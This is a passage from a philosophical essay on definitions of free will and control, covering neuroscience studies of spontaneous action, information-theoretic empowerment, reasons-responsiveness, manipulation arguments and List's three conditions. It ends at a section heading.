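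In matching pennies, the player's choices don't have to be undetermined either, because the chaotic rule with a secret starting number would work as well for her as a radioactive switch.

### Adaptive access to unpredictability

The psychologist Hills (2019) makes this kind of tool central to his account of free will in *Neurocognitive free will*. He calls the capacity "adaptive access to unpredictability", meaning that an organism can turn the variability of its behaviour up or down as its situation demands. One of the two main uses he gives for it is outwitting adversaries. Cockroaches fleeing predators select their direction from a repertoire, and two wasps fighting over a hole for their eggs do best if each draws its fighting time from a range of values and doesn't reveal it. Footballers taking penalty kicks have the same problem as players of matching pennies.

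The other use is exploration. The bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims in one direction while conditions improve, and picks a new direction at random when they get worse. When the psychologist Edward Thorndike locked hungry cats in puzzle boxes, they tried more or less random actions until something worked, and then became more systematic. In another experiment, porpoises rewarded only for actions they had never performed before learned to produce new ones.

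Access to unpredictability can't be sufficient for free will if a bacterium has it, and Hills adds three other requirements. The unpredictability must serve a hierarchy of goals, as when someone who wants coffee and finds no milk considers going to the shop or drinking it black. The agent must deliberate by searching memory and imagining outcomes. And a conscious self must take part in producing and choosing the alternatives. There is some evidence of the search in rats. When a rat reaches a fork, cells in its hippocampus that normally respond to particular places fire in sequence, as if the rat were running ahead along one route and then another. These sequences occur more often in places the rat hardly knows, and less often once it has a favourite route.

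Hills argues that unpredictability involves conscious effort, citing experiments in which people try to produce random sequences of numbers. Their sequences become more predictable under time pressure, or when they have to do another demanding task at the same time, such as remembering a changing series of letters. People with damage to brain areas associated with self-control also produce more predictable sequences. This is good evidence that people need effort to avoid patterns, but weaker evidence of where the unpredictability comes from, because a person might use the effort only to suppress habits. Hills thinks the source matters little for most purposes. It may be ordinary noise from ion channels and synapses, which could be deterministic, or quantum events that the brain amplifies.

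Hills's reply to the luck objection is less convincing. He says a healthy person always makes the choice most consistent with her identity, because she constructs that identity while deliberating. But then any choice would be consistent with it, even one she regretted a minute later. Hills also claims that his account meets Kane's requirement, because a person's reasons arise together with the alternatives she thinks of. But Kane asked for two possible choices after the *same* deliberation, and on Hills's account a different choice comes from a different deliberation.

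Hills treats free will as a matter of degree, with a trade-off between the coherence of the self, which is the "will", and the randomness that makes it "free". He says we would have no freedom at one extreme and no will at the other. On this view the diner, who knows what he likes and hardly considers anything else, seems close to having no freedom, although his order is one of the clearest cases of a free act. It would be better to say that people need the *capacity* to vary their behaviour when they have reason to, and that they lose nothing by leaving it unused.

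### Fruit flies in an empty arena

Nobody can tell from erratic behaviour alone whether an animal is producing the variation or merely failing to suppress noise. Maye, Hsieh and colleagues (2007), in *Order in Spontaneous Behavior*, tried to distinguish these possibilities in fruit flies. They glued each fly to a small hook so that it flew in place inside a cylindrical arena, and an instrument measured its attempts to turn left or right. Thirteen flies saw only a blank white wall for 30 minutes, so nothing in their surroundings could cue their turns. Two more groups of 13 could rotate the arena by trying to turn. One saw a single black stripe, and the other saw an even pattern of dashes.

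Long gaps between turns were more common than they would be if the turns came from simple noise, in which a turn is equally likely at every moment, like the click of a Geiger counter. A noisy process whose rate wanders at random can produce the right proportion of long gaps, so the team also tested the order of the gaps. They shuffled each fly's gaps into random sequences, which kept every length but destroyed the order. The real sequences had a structure that the shuffled ones lacked, so the flies' gaps depended on earlier gaps. Shuffling made no clear difference to the simulated process with a wandering rate.

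The team then fitted models to part of each record and used them to forecast the rest. Models in which small differences could grow made better forecasts than models in which they could not, which suggested a process like the chaotic rule rather than a series of independent random events. A simulated fly with three interacting circuits showed the same signature only when the team ran it in an unstable state, and its behaviour then stopped resembling a real fly's. Maye and colleagues concluded that a largely deterministic process in the brain generates the variation, and that evolution has tuned it. *Approximations of algorithmic and structural complexity validate cognitive-behavioral experimental results* (2023) reanalysed the data with different measures and also found little randomness in flies without stimuli.

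These results are strong evidence that the turning is not just noise, but weaker evidence that the fly controls it, because a chaotic pendulum, which controls nothing, would probably pass similar tests for hidden order. Control requires the variation to change with the fly's needs, and there are some signs that it does. The pattern of turning differed among the three groups, and the pattern in the flies that saw dashes was close to an efficient way of searching for scarce food. Maye and colleagues also cite an experiment on walking flies in which blocking one small brain structure changed the timing of their movements. These findings show how a brain could use a deterministic process as a source of unpredictability, though they don't make a fly free in the sense that a person is.

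### Noise and the moment of movement

The best-known human case in which noise might set off an action comes from an experiment by the physiologist Benjamin Libet. He asked people to flex a hand whenever they felt like it, and to note the position of a rotating clock hand when they first felt the urge. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the readiness potential, a slow build-up of negative voltage that can begin a second or more before a voluntary movement. Hans Kornhuber and Lüder Deecke discovered it in 1965. In Libet's experiment, the readiness potential began at least 300 milliseconds before the reported urge. Many people concluded that the brain decides before the feeling of deciding arises.

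Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, explained the build-up differently. In their model, activity *x* in the brain's movement system changes at each small step of time Δ*t* by

Δ*x* = (*I* − *kx*)Δ*t* + *cξ*√Δ*t*

Here *I* is a constant push, which represents the instruction to move at some point. The term *kx* is a leak that drains activity away, and *ξ* is a new random number at each step, scaled by *c*. The person moves when *x* reaches a threshold. The published values are *I* = 0.11 and *k* = 0.5, so without noise *x* would level off at *I*/*k* = 0.22, below the threshold of 0.298. The push brings *x* near the threshold, and a random fluctuation eventually takes it across.

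The build-up then appears when researchers align many recordings by the moment of movement and average the activity leading up to it. Every recording ends in a crossing, so *x* must be high at the end, and because *x* changes gradually, it tends to be fairly high shortly before. The average therefore rises smoothly, even if nothing in any single trial began preparing for the movement two seconds earlier.

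Sixteen people each first completed 50 trials of Libet's task, pressing a button whenever they liked after the first three seconds. The team chose the model's settings to fit how long people waited, then used the same settings to predict the shape of the readiness potential in the 14 people who showed a clear one. The prediction accounted for 96 percent of the variation in the average curve up to 150 milliseconds before the press.

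Schurger and colleagues also tested a prediction in 150 further trials, in which a click sometimes told people to press at once. If activity is always drifting up and down, people should respond fastest when it happens to be near the threshold. In the half-second before the click, the voltage was more negative when the response was fast than when it was slow, although nobody could have known that the click was coming. If the decision is the moment activity crosses the threshold, it happens about 150 milliseconds before the press, which is also when people reported the urge. Schurger and colleagues said that the readiness potential could reflect spontaneous fluctuations, but that they had not proved that it does.

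Schurger (2018), in *Specific Relationship between the Shape of the Readiness Potential, Subjective Decision Time*, replaced the model's independent random numbers with noise that is correlated over time, as brain noise is, and confirmed two new predictions. Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues (2018), in *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action*, found that the brain signal varied less from trial to trial before self-initiated actions than before instructed ones. The model could match this only if the noise became weaker, which suggests that the brain regulates the noise.

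Bogler, Grujičić and Haynes (2023) criticize the 2012 model in *Clarifying the nature of stochastic fluctuations and accumulation processes in spontaneous movements*. They point out that nobody has measured the fluctuations directly and that the 2012 team inferred them from averages. They also simulated 10,000 trials with the published settings and added up the inputs to the accumulator before each crossing. The constant push contributed 0.7 on average and the noise contributed 0. They compare this to a strong person leaning on a stuck door that finally opens when a weak person rattles it. The noise explains why one trial is longer than another, but most of the accumulation comes from the constant push.

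They add that a model without any noise during the trial also fits. In this "ballistic" model, chance sets the starting level of activity and the speed at which it rises, and activity then increases in a straight line until it reaches the threshold. This model also explains the fast responses to clicks. It fixes the moment of movement from the start of the trial, whereas in the other model that moment stays open until just before the press.

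*Probing for intentions* (Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz, 2025) tests competing accounts of the readiness potential. If a tone sounded before people had moved, they had to hold still and say whether they had been preparing to press. Among the 20 people in the analysis, the voltage before the tone was the same whether they answered yes or no, and the data were about eleven times more probable if there was no difference than if there was one. The older view of the readiness potential as preparation implies a difference, and so does the ballistic model. The noise model is compatible with no difference, but only if people judge their own readiness by how their brain activity changes in the 200 milliseconds *after* the tone. That assumption is plausible but still needs its own test.

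The dispute is unresolved. *Mesoscale cortex-wide neural dynamics predict self-initiated actions in mice* (2022) found that the signals preceding a lever pull changed in some animals as they practised, which pure noise would not explain. *Tracing the neural trajectories of evidence accumulation and motor preparation processes* (2026) leaves open whether readiness potentials show a gradual accumulation or only the final threshold crossing.

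If the noise model is right, the moment of crossing is random, and *From Freedom From to Freedom To* (2019) raises the worry that it is then unclear what the conscious decision to move *now* contributes. In this task it may contribute very little, but that would not matter much, because the volunteers had already agreed to press a button at some moment and had no reason to prefer one moment to another. Chance would have settled a detail they had left open, just as it may settle when someone reading a newspaper reaches for a cup of coffee.

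The model would be more troubling if it applied to choices that people care about. It implies a readiness potential before arbitrary choices but not before deliberate ones, because noise should dominate only when reasons don't. *Neural precursors of decisions that matter* (2019) tested this and reported no such potential before deliberate decisions. So the experiments most often used against free will may concern only the kind of choice in which chance does the least harm.

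### Palmer's deterministic noise

In *A Deterministic Model of Free Will*, the physicist Tim Palmer combines noise from the smallest scales of nature with a way of controlling its effects. The noise comes from chaos. Palmer estimates that an uncertainty of one Planck length, about 10^−35 metres, in a billiard ball's position would make its direction completely unpredictable after about 16 collisions. He assumes that information from below that scale constantly affects larger things, including brains.

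On the usual picture of determinism, all this information was there at the Big Bang, so the Big Bang fixed every later choice. Palmer instead proposes "just-in-time initialisation", in which a value below the Planck scale is set only when it is about to affect larger scales. The laws then turn that value into a single definite result, so he calls the model deterministic, even though no choice was settled in advance.

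Palmer's model gives an unusual account of "could have done otherwise". If everything depended on the Big Bang, a different choice today would require a different beginning, which would almost certainly have changed countless other things too. In Palmer's model, changing one late value changes that choice and leaves the rest of the world as it was.

Whether this is determinism depends on what counts as the state of the world. If the late values belong to the state before they arrive, the past fixes the choice. Otherwise, the past leaves more than one future open, and the world is not deterministic by van Inwagen's definition. Potter and colleagues start from a similar idea about missing digits and conclude that the world is not deterministic. Palmer's label seems less important than his mechanism, because the agent does not choose the late values in either case.

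The agent contributes the control, an idea Palmer borrows from a computing technique called stochastic rounding. Under ordinary rounding, a computer always rounds 2.3 to 2, and the errors add up in long calculations. Stochastic rounding gives 2 in 70 percent of cases and 3 in 30 percent, so the average stays at 2.3. Palmer thinks that a person's past experience and reflection similarly set the probability of acting, and that noise then determines whether the person acts. Someone who has considered a job offer abroad many times, and has leaned towards accepting on 40 percent of those occasions, will accept with a probability of about 0.4 when the time comes to decide.

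Palmer uses this to answer Sam Harris, who objected that if random events in his brain caused him to have a second cup of coffee, his will had nothing to do with it. Palmer replies that this describes only someone who doesn't care either way, and so has a 0.5 probability of having the coffee. Someone who really wants it has a probability of perhaps 0.9 and would be surprised to find himself refusing. This is a good reply to the claim that any noise destroys control, and it makes clear where chance enters.

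Palmer also claims that deciding this way is rational. If we think there is a 40 percent probability that accepting is the better option, he says, we should accept on 40 percent of such occasions. This is wrong as a general rule, because someone who always declines will be right 60 percent of the time, while someone who accepts 40 percent of the time will be right only 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 52 percent of the time. Palmer's other reasons are better. A quick random decision can beat a slow perfect one when a predator is approaching, it uses little of the brain's energy, and people who occasionally try the less promising option learn things that cautious people don't. These reasons support using noise in particular circumstances, as in matching pennies, but not in every decision.

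The model also has trouble with moral responsibility. Palmer says that a probability of 0 or 1 means complete control, since the noise then makes no difference. But he also says that a four-year-old who fires his father's gun and a man whose brain tumour drives him to kill both act with a probability close to 1, and he excuses both. He holds a healthy adult who kills for fun responsible, because the killer must have known the consequences and so had a probability well below 1. The people with the most control by Palmer's measure are therefore the ones he holds least responsible. His probability measures how much the noise matters compared with everything else that went into the decision, and a tumour can outweigh the noise as much as a good reason can.

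## Specifying what counts as control

Palmer's probability measures how much an act depends on noise, but not whether the person would have acted differently if her reasons had been different. Control requires that what happens depends on what the person does, and that what she does depends on what she wants or has reason to do. Information theory offers a way to measure the first dependence.

### Control in bits

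Suppose a woman can press one of four buttons in a lift, which then takes her to one of four rooms. In building A, each button always leads to its own room. In building B, a randomiser picks the room regardless of which button she presses. In building C, each button leads to its own room 70 percent of the time and to each of the other three rooms 10 percent of the time.

A friend who can't see the buttons thinks she is equally likely to press any of them. In every building he has one chance in four of guessing her room, which amounts to log₂ 4 = 2 bits of uncertainty. If he sees which button she presses, he is certain of the room in building A and no wiser in building B. In building C his remaining uncertainty is

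0.7 log₂(1/0.7) + 3 × 0.1 log₂(1/0.1) ≈ 0.36 + 1.00 = 1.36 bits

Her control is the difference that the button makes to his uncertainty.

| Building | Uncertainty before he sees the button | Uncertainty afterwards | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| B | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| C | 2 bits | 1.36 bits | 0.64 bits |

Her destination is equally hard to guess in all three buildings, but she has full control in A and none in B, so control and unpredictability are different quantities.

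Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, call this kind of control "empowerment". In symbols, if *A* is the action and *S* the state that the agent later perceives, empowerment is the largest value that

*I*(*A*; *S*) = *H*(*S*) − *H*(*S*|*A*)

can take over all the ways of distributing probability among the actions. *H*(*S*) is the uncertainty about the state, and *H*(*S*|*A*) is what remains of it once we know the action. Engineers call the same maximum the capacity of a channel, meaning the most information that a noisy line can reliably carry.

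The definition uses a maximum because people don't press buttons at random. If the woman always wants the library, she always presses the same button, and her friend learns nothing from seeing it. Her actual behaviour then carries 0 bits, although in building A she could have gone anywhere. The diner's habitual orders carry almost no information for the same reason. To measure what an agent could do, Klyubin and colleagues imagine removing whatever controls its behaviour and letting an independent random source choose the actions of the "empty shell" that is left. They call the resulting distributions "free will" distributions. As in a Bell test, the phrase means only that nothing else in the system influences the choice.

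Salge, Glackin and Polani explain in *Empowerment* (2013) that, in a deterministic world, an agent's empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states it can reach. In one of their examples, an agent in a maze can move one square north, east, south or west, or stay put. In the open it can reach five squares in one step, which gives log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. In a corner it can reach only three, which gives about 1.6 bits. An agent with no empowerment has no influence that it can perceive, and Salge and colleagues regard this as equivalent to death.

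### Control that serves nobody's goals

Leaving out the controller also leaves out most of what distinguishes a free act from an unfree one. A sleepwalker has the same arms and legs as when he is awake, so his empowerment hardly changes, except to the extent that he perceives less.

The formula also leaves out goals. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes a person who has one of four possible goals and three steps in which to act. A robot helper can give this person either of two control panels. The first has seven switches that affect nothing the person cares about. At each step the person can flip one switch or none, so there are 8³ = 512 possible histories, and empowerment is 9 bits. The second panel lets the person reach any one of the four goals at any of the three steps,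 or none, so there are 13 possible histories, and empowerment is 3.70 bits. A robot that maximised empowerment would therefore give the person the first panel, even though it doesn't help them reach any goal.

Crossed wires don't change the measure either. In another of their examples, a person pursues one of two possible goals, and a panel brings about that goal 90 percent of the time. If somebody swaps the wires, the panel brings about the other goal just as reliably, so she never gets the one she wants. In both cases, an observer who sees the result learns 0.9 bits about what she wanted.

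Ruiz-Serra and colleagues assume that the woman in the lift keeps pursuing her goals in the same way after the swap. After one or two visits to the cellar, a real person would probably start pressing the cellar button whenever she wanted the library. Empowerment doesn't measure this ability to adjust, because it covers only the connection between button and room, and adjusting changes the connection between what she wants and what she does.

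### Systems that would change their policy

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) use this ability to define agency in *Discovering Agents*. In their definition, an agent is a system that would adapt its policy, the rule by which it acts, if its actions had different effects on the world. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops water well, but it would not change if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent.

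Their main example is a mouse on three squares in a row. It starts in the middle and chooses left or right, but there is ice, and a quarter of the time it slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If it chooses left, the probability is 0.3. Suppose somebody changes the setup so that the cheese is usually on the left, and gives the mouse enough trials to find out. A mouse that is after the cheese will start choosing left. It will also start choosing left if the cheese is still usually on the right but the ice now reverses its direction three times out of four.

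A further intervention shows the mouse's goal. If its position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, the mouse would stop adjusting to changes in the ice. It would still adjust to changes in the cheese as long as its choice affected whether it got it. So the mouse values its position only as a means to the cheese. With enough such interventions, an experimenter can work out a system's goals without assuming them at the start.

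This helps explain how a preference differs from a dial setting. If an engineer replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold, and the room gets colder. By contrast, if the waiter tells the diner that the lemonade contains vodka, the diner orders something else, although his preference has not changed. Kenton and colleagues add that the thermostat *together with its designers* does count as an agent, because designers who knew about the cooler would have built the thermostat differently.

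Kenton and colleagues can prove that their procedure finds the right agents only if they assume that every agent responds to each change with its best available policy, and people often don't. Their results also depend on which variables the experimenter includes. If the model of the mouse left out the cheese, the procedure would identify the mouse's position as its goal. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) concludes from this that whether something is the source of its own actions always depends on the choice of variables. List's macrostates raised the same difficulty, and the remedy is again to name the variables.

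*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) objects that accounts like this one describe agents from the outside and omit the causal role of beliefs and desires. That seems right, but a definition can also require that the agent's mental states make a difference to the act. A more serious limitation here is that a mouse passes the test, and so might a company that sets its prices to maximise profit, though few people would say that either has free will in the full sense.

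### Wanting to want

In 1971 Harry Frankfurt proposed that people differ from other animals in having second-order desires, which are desires to have or not to have some other desire. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as take a drug. Frankfurt called it a second-order volition when a person wants a particular desire to be the one that moves her to act. On his account, a person exercises free will when she brings her will into line with these volitions. An addict who takes the drug while wishing that his craving would not win lacks free will, because the will he acts on is not the one he wants. A "wanton" acts on whichever desire is strongest and doesn't care which it is.

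This identifies a kind of control that the mouse lacks. But second-order desires can conflict too, and if a third-order desire has to settle the conflict, a fourth may have to settle the next one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *State of the Art*, Frankfurt answered in 1987 that a person identifies with a desire if she has an unopposed second-order volition in its favour and judges that more deliberation would not change her mind. An addict who has drearily resigned himself to his craving would meet that condition, so Frankfurt later required the person's endorsement to be active and wholehearted.

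Requiring a second-order volition behind every free act would be too demanding. The diner may never have considered whether he wants to dislike alcohol, yet he orders freely. A more reasonable condition is that he would not disown the dislike if he thought about it. But even then, endorsement is not enough for control. Someone may wholeheartedly approve of a craving so strong that no reason could stop him from taking the drug, whatever the harm to himself or others.

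### Responding to reasons

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza make responsiveness to reasons central to control. Fischer distinguishes regulative control, which requires alternatives that the agent can actually bring about, from guidance control, which requires only that the agent steer her behaviour in the way that free agents do. Fischer (1999) writes in *The Value of Moral Responsibility* that a person can control her behaviour "without having control over it".

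Suppose that in building D somebody has secretly wired all four lift buttons to the library. The woman wants to read, presses the library button and arrives there. Her empowerment is 0 bits, as in building B, and she has no regulative control over which room she reaches. But she gets there because she wants to, which is not true of anyone who happens to reach the library in building B. Empowerment measures something close to regulative control, but it does not measure guidance control. Fischer thinks that only guidance control is necessary for moral responsibility, for much the same reasons as Frankfurt, whose Jones is in the same position as the woman in building D.

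A definition of control as responsiveness to reasons must specify how responsive a person has to be. If she had to respond to every good reason, nobody who knowingly did wrong would be acting freely. If responding to a single possible reason were enough, the condition would be too weak. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Matilda, who is enjoying a waltz and wouldn't stop for $100. If she would stop for exactly $1,000 but not for $1,001 or any other sum, she responds to a reason, but not in a way that makes sense. If she would stop for $1,000 or more, and for other incentives of similar weight, her responses form a sane pattern, even if she would keep dancing after hearing that her mother had been injured.

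Fischer and Ravizza call this moderate reasons-responsiveness. They separate receptivity, the ability to recognise reasons, from reactivity, the ability to act on them. Matilda may recognise the news about her mother as a reason to stop, and say that she really ought to, without acting on it. They also require some response to moral reasons. Someone who follows List in separating free will from responsibility can drop that requirement.

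Michael McKenna and Paul Russell point out an oddity in this account. If determinism is true, Matilda would ignore the news about her mother every time the same situation recurred. We blame her for ignoring that reason, but the evidence that she was in control is her response to other reasons, such as money. This oddity seems tolerable because we judge most abilities this way. A goalkeeper who lets in an easy shot was able to save it if he reliably saves similar ones. An incompatibilist will answer, as List did about the pianist who freezes at an audition, that having a general ability doesn't mean being able to succeed on this occasion.

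Fischer and Ravizza apply their test to the process that produces the act, which they call the mechanism, and not to the whole person. This helps with the sleepwalker. When awake, he would stop at once if somebody screamed, but the process that moves him at night presumably would not. The weak point is that they have no general rule for deciding when two situations involve the same mechanism. Ishtiyaque Haji suggests holding fixed the desire that leads to the action and the person's scheme of values, so an experimenter would at least know what to keep the same.

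### Plum and the neuroscientists

All these conditions describe how an agent works at the time of the act. Derk Pereboom's four-case argument is meant to show that this is not enough. A man called Plum kills Ms White for selfish reasons in each case:

- In case 1, neuroscientists control Plum by a radio-like technology. They press buttons just before he starts to reason, so that he reasons selfishly.
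- In case 2, neuroscientists programmed him at the start of his life to reason selfishly in most situations, and have no control over him now.
- In case 3, a strict upbringing at home and in his community had the same effect.
- In case 4, Plum is an ordinary person in a deterministic world.

Plum does not act out of character or from an irresistible desire. He wants to have the desire he acts on, he would choose differently in some situations where the selfish reasons were different, and he follows moral reasons when the selfish ones are weak. So he seems to meet the conditions of Hume, Frankfurt, and Fischer and Ravizza. Pereboom expects us to agree that Plum is not responsible in case 1, and finds no difference between one case and the next that would make Plum responsible. He thinks the best explanation for Plum's lack of responsibility is that factors beyond Plum's control determine what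 Plum does in every case. If so, nobody in a deterministic world is responsible for anything.

Compatibilists have two kinds of reply. Hard-liners accept that Plum can be free and responsible even when others have manipulated him. Frankfurt, for example, says that a manipulator may succeed in giving somebody a whole new character, and that this person is then responsible for what follows from it. Michael McKenna, another hard-liner, starts from the ordinary case at the other end of the series in *Resisting the Manipulation Argument*. He argues that it isn't obvious that an ordinary person in a deterministic world lacks responsibility, so if the cases really are alike, it isn't obvious that Plum lacks it in case 1 either. Moore thinks that such replies fail because they rely too heavily on how things look from the agent's own point of view.

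Soft-liners say that Plum fails some condition in at least one of the cases. Demetriou (2012), in *Free Will Fundamentals*, argues that Pereboom's description of case 1 is ambiguous about what causes what. The neuroscientists are said to be "directly producing his every state from moment to moment", yet Plum is also supposed to be reasoning. Demetriou concludes that on every interpretation that could support Pereboom's argument, the manipulation destroys Plum's agency, so we can't draw conclusions from the case about agents who are merely determined.

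The conditions given so far support Demetriou about case 1. Suppose Ms White's death would not benefit Plum. If he spares her only because the neuroscientists press different buttons, the neuroscientists are responding to the change. Plum responds only in combination with them, as the thermostat adapts only in combination with its designers. In case 2, by contrast, the programmers are no longer involved, and Plum would adjust to new circumstances by himself. He has as much control at the time of the act as an ordinary selfish man does.

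A soft-liner who wants to excuse Plum in case 2 as well needs another condition. In *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, Pereboom mentions a common candidate, that nobody has intentionally manipulated the agent. But if lightning had rewired Plum's brain in exactly the same way, he would meet this condition and still not seem any freer.

Fischer and Ravizza prefer a condition about the agent's history. They require the mechanism to be the agent's own, and a person makes it her own by coming to see that her choices affect the world and that others may fairly praise or blame her for them. She must also have reached these beliefs in an appropriate way, not by brainwashing. An awkward consequence is that someone who never accepted that anyone could fairly blame him would escape responsibility. Critics also ask whether a sufficiently skilled manipulator could install the right beliefs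 along with everything else.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the two kinds of condition to weight and sunburn. We can find out what something weighs without knowing its past, but a burn is a sunburn only if the sun caused it. If free will is like sunburn and requires a history, an exact duplicate of the diner, formed a minute ago, would not order freely. That is hard to believe, because the duplicate would have the same tastes, consider the same reasons and respond to the same news about the vodka.

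An agent's history seems to matter to blame. In 1987 the philosopher Gary Watson discussed Robert Harris, who callously murdered two boys and whose early life had consisted almost entirely of abuse and detention. Readers who learn about that life often feel less sure about blaming him, although nothing in it shows that he was incapable of controlling himself. So a definition of free will could describe only the agent's present workings and leave history to a theory of blame. A philosopher who defines free will as whatever control responsibility requires cannot take this option.

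### Controlling one's own character

A history condition can also ask for too much. Galen Strawson, in *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, presents what he calls the Basic Argument. Klemick, in *Two Sorts of Self-Creation*, sets out a well-known version, which runs roughly as follows:

1. You do what you do, in any situation, because of the way you are.
2. So to be ultimately responsible for what you do, you must be ultimately responsible for the way you are, at least in certain mental respects.
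3. You cannot be ultimately responsible for the way you are.
4. So you cannot be ultimately responsible for what you do.

Strawson defends the third step with a regress. To be responsible for your character, you would need to have chosen it on the basis of earlier preferences. You would also have to be responsible for those preferences, which means having chosen them on the basis of still earlier ones, and so on. Nobody can complete an infinite series of choices. The argument doesn't depend on determinism, because if chance changed your character, you would not have chosen that either.

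In *Constitutive Moral Luck and Strawson's Argument for the Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, Hartman attacks the second step. Common sense partly supports the idea that we must have created ourselves to be responsible, but also contradicts it. We may feel that a cruel childhood excuses a person, yet we admire a generous woman without first checking that she made herself generous. Hartman thinks this ambivalence undermines the argument. Mele's small boy, who earns a little credit for not snatching a toy, suggests a different weakness, since the boy never had to choose a whole character first.

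If free will is defined by control, the second step of Strawson's argument is the one to reject. An agent can control an outcome without controlling everything that her control depends on. A driver controls a car that she didn't design. The woman in building A has 2 bits of control no matter who installed the lift, and she guides herself to the library no matter how she came to love books. Strawson could accept all this and reply that this kind of control isn't enough for anyone to deserve punishment. He may be right, but his argument is then about desert, and nothing could still satisfy a definition of free will that requires ultimate control over one's own character.

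Jenann Ismael's book *How Physics Makes Us Free* (2016) offers a more modest account of self-made control. *Architects of Our Own Experience* (Evans, 2024) explains that Ismael answers the consequence argument by saying that we import the idea of compulsion into physics from our own experience of pushing and pulling things. On her view, the laws of nature are patterns in what happens, not "iron rails", and our actions help make up those patterns. Incompatibilists who think that laws govern events will not accept this, and physics does not seem to settle the disagreement.

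Ismael's positive claim, that human beings are self-governing systems, does not depend on that view of laws. A thermostat's state follows the temperature around it, but the response of a system that can represent the world, and itself as part of it, can depend on more than its surroundings. Two people in the same restaurant with the same menu order different drinks because their memories, tastes and plans differ. In Ismael's terms, self-governance decouples behaviour from the environment and makes deliberate control possible. The mouse also learns, so humans differ from it in degree, but the difference is large.

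Evans takes the idea further and argues that freedom is most fully developed when people deliberately change their own minds, for instance by controlling what they attend to. People can have some control over their characters even though, as Strawson would rightly say, the wish to change must come from a character that nobody chose. An addict might enter a clinic because she wants to be rid of her craving, and she would have stayed at home if she hadn't minded it. She has some control over what she will want next year, even though she never chose to be someone who minds the craving.

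## Complete definitions applied to the test systems

The addict who enters the clinic has options, and her wish to be rid of the craving makes a difference to what she does. A complete definition must specify which of these features a system needs, and how much of each. Three recent proposals do this differently. Christian List gives three conditions, the neuroscientist Paul Verschure describes six capacities that come in degrees, and the physicist Ian Durham offers a formula that produces a number.

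### List's three conditions

According to List, a system has free will if and only if it meets these conditions:

- Intentional agency: it acts towards goals, on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- Alternative possibilities: it has different courses of action to choose from.
- Causal control: its intentional states are the difference-making causes of what it does.

Here, a belief represents what things are like, and a desire represents a target state or a ranking of such states. The relevant alternatives are those at the level of agency, so a deterministic system can have them. List assumes that the conditions, perhaps with some fine-tuning, are jointly necessary and sufficient.

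To tell whether a system meets these conditions, List adapts a test from Daniel Dennett. Dennett holds that if treating something as having beliefs and desires lets us predict it usefully and extensively, it is an agent by definition. List thinks this makes agency depend too much on the interpreter. He treats the success of such an explanation as evidence that the system really is an agent, just as a driving licence is evidence that somebody can drive but doesn't make them able to. Physicists likewise believe in gravity because it explains how things move. On this view, we should ascribe free will to a system when we have good explanatory reasons to see it as an agent that chooses and controls its actions.

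List's point that such explanations presuppose options applies to machines too. Someone who asks why a self-driving car drove on at a junction rather than stopping assumes that it could have done either.

The definition is short and most of it can be checked, but it leaves some ordinary cases unclear. List says that a person who acts from compulsion does not meet the conditions, and it isn't obvious which one he fails. A compulsive drinker's craving is a desire, and it affects whether he drinks. A shopkeeper could explain his purchases by what he wants and what he can afford. List would probably have to say that the compulsion removes the alternative, but his definition has no rule for treating a compulsion as a limit and an ordinary preference as part of the choice.

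A company that sets its prices to maximise profit also seems to meet all three conditions for free will. List accepts this, though many people will find it odd. He cites Kendy Hess, who responds to the worry that outside forces control corporations by arguing that they act from their own mechanisms, which respond to reasons. Anyone who finds free will in a company absurd will want to add a condition, and consciousness is the obvious candidate.

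### Why the chess program does not count

The chess program also seems to meet the conditions, since it selects among options by a standard. List replies that we can describe the program without mentioning choice. Its possible states are the positions on the board, and a fixed function takes each position to the next. The thermostat has a similar description. List says we should not attribute free will to a system unless seeing it as a choosing agent is "explanatorily clearly superior" to not doing so. Since the mechanical descriptions of the program and the thermostat work just as well, and are by some standards simpler, we would be over-interpreting both systems if we attributed free will to them.

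Every deterministic system has a function of this kind, including the diner if his brain is deterministic, so the function's existence alone can't exclude the chess program. The test must be whether somebody can write the function down and use it. The thermostat's function takes one line, which is to switch on below 20 degrees and off above. For chess, a table of positions and replies would have more entries than anybody could store. The practical way to state the function is "play the move with the highest score", and List concedes in a note that someone who needs the score to state the rule has arguably not eliminated the language of choice.

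The rule also seems to make the verdict depend on the observer. Laplace's demon could calculate the diner's order from the positions of his atoms, without considering his tastes. A child who plays against the computer may need to think of it as trying to capture her queen. List can answer that explanations are only evidence, so the diner isn't unfree just because the demon can ignore his tastes. But then the lack of any need for an agential explanation is also only evidence. It gives us a reason not to credit the chess program with free will, which is all List claims in his rule, but it doesn't settle whether the program lacks it.

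One way to remove the dependence on the observer is to specify the outcome to be explained, the accuracy required and the range of circumstances, then compare the length of the shortest description of the system that mentions goals with that of the shortest one that doesn't. Apart from the choice of language for the descriptions, these lengths do not depend on the observer.

If the outcome is the program's exact next move, a description without goals must contain the whole scoring rule. A description on which the program "wants" a high score must contain the same rule, so mentioning goals has no advantage and List's verdict holds. If the outcome is only whether the program beats a beginner, the description without goals still needs the scoring rule, while "it is trying to win, and it plays well" takes one line, so the agential explanation is clearly better. The verdict on the chess program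 therefore depends on which question we ask, but not on who asks it. The thermostat's mechanical description is one line long either way. For the diner, "he dislikes alcohol" is far shorter than any account of his neurons, whichever restaurant we ask about.

List's exclusion of the thermostat therefore holds, but his exclusion of the chess program holds only for some questions. This isn't a serious problem for the definition, since the chess program was already the least clear of the six cases. However, anyone who applies the definition has to name the outcome in advance.

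### Verschure's six capacities

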